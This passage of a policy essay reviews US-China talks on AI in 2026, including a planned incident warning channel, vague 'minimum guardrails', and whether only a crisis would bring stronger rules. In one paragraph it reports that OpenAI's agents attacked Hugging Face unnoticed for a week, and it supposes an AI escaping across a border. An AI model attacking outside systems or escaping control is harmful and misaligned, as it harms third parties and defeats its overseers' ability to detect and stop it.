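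Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that after the first meeting, in Beijing, both governments confirmed plans for talks on AI. Bessent said the talks would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", a concern more about misuse than rogue AI.

In September, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. As late as 17 November, the governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds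 Remain Unclear* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. That is worth having, but it concerns how armed forces choose to use AI, so it doesn't address rogue AI, which by definition acts in ways nobody chose.

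The warning channel could help if an AI escaped across a border, because the developer's country could tell the other what to look for and how to shut the AI out. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and in July OpenAI itself took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The channel's usefulness will therefore depend on the monitoring and the reporting duties in each country.

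Neither leader seems to want much more than this. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). In Shenzhen he repeated his opposition to strong regulation. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both men had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow development.

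Some influential people in China are keener on cooperation. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called at the Munich Security Conference in February for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Just before the May summit, the official *People's Daily* called AI safety a shared challenge for the two countries. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expects Trump and Xi to meet again there.

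### Will it take a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. Crises have led to international agreements before. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

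The events of summer 2026 fit this view reasonably well. A frightening but limited set of incidents led to a warning channel and a dialogue within a few months, but no limits on development. A worse incident might lead to stronger measures.

Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan, however. According to the draft treaty's commentary, monitoring gets harder the longer AI capabilities advance before an agreement begins. More chips will be in unknown hands by then, and a dangerous model may need fewer of them. The crisis may also be too small to change minds in Washington and Beijing, or too large to recover from. Governments that expect to negotiate in a hurry could at least settle the technical questions now, such as which incidents count, who takes emergency calls and how an inspector would find 4,000 chips in an ordinary warehouse.
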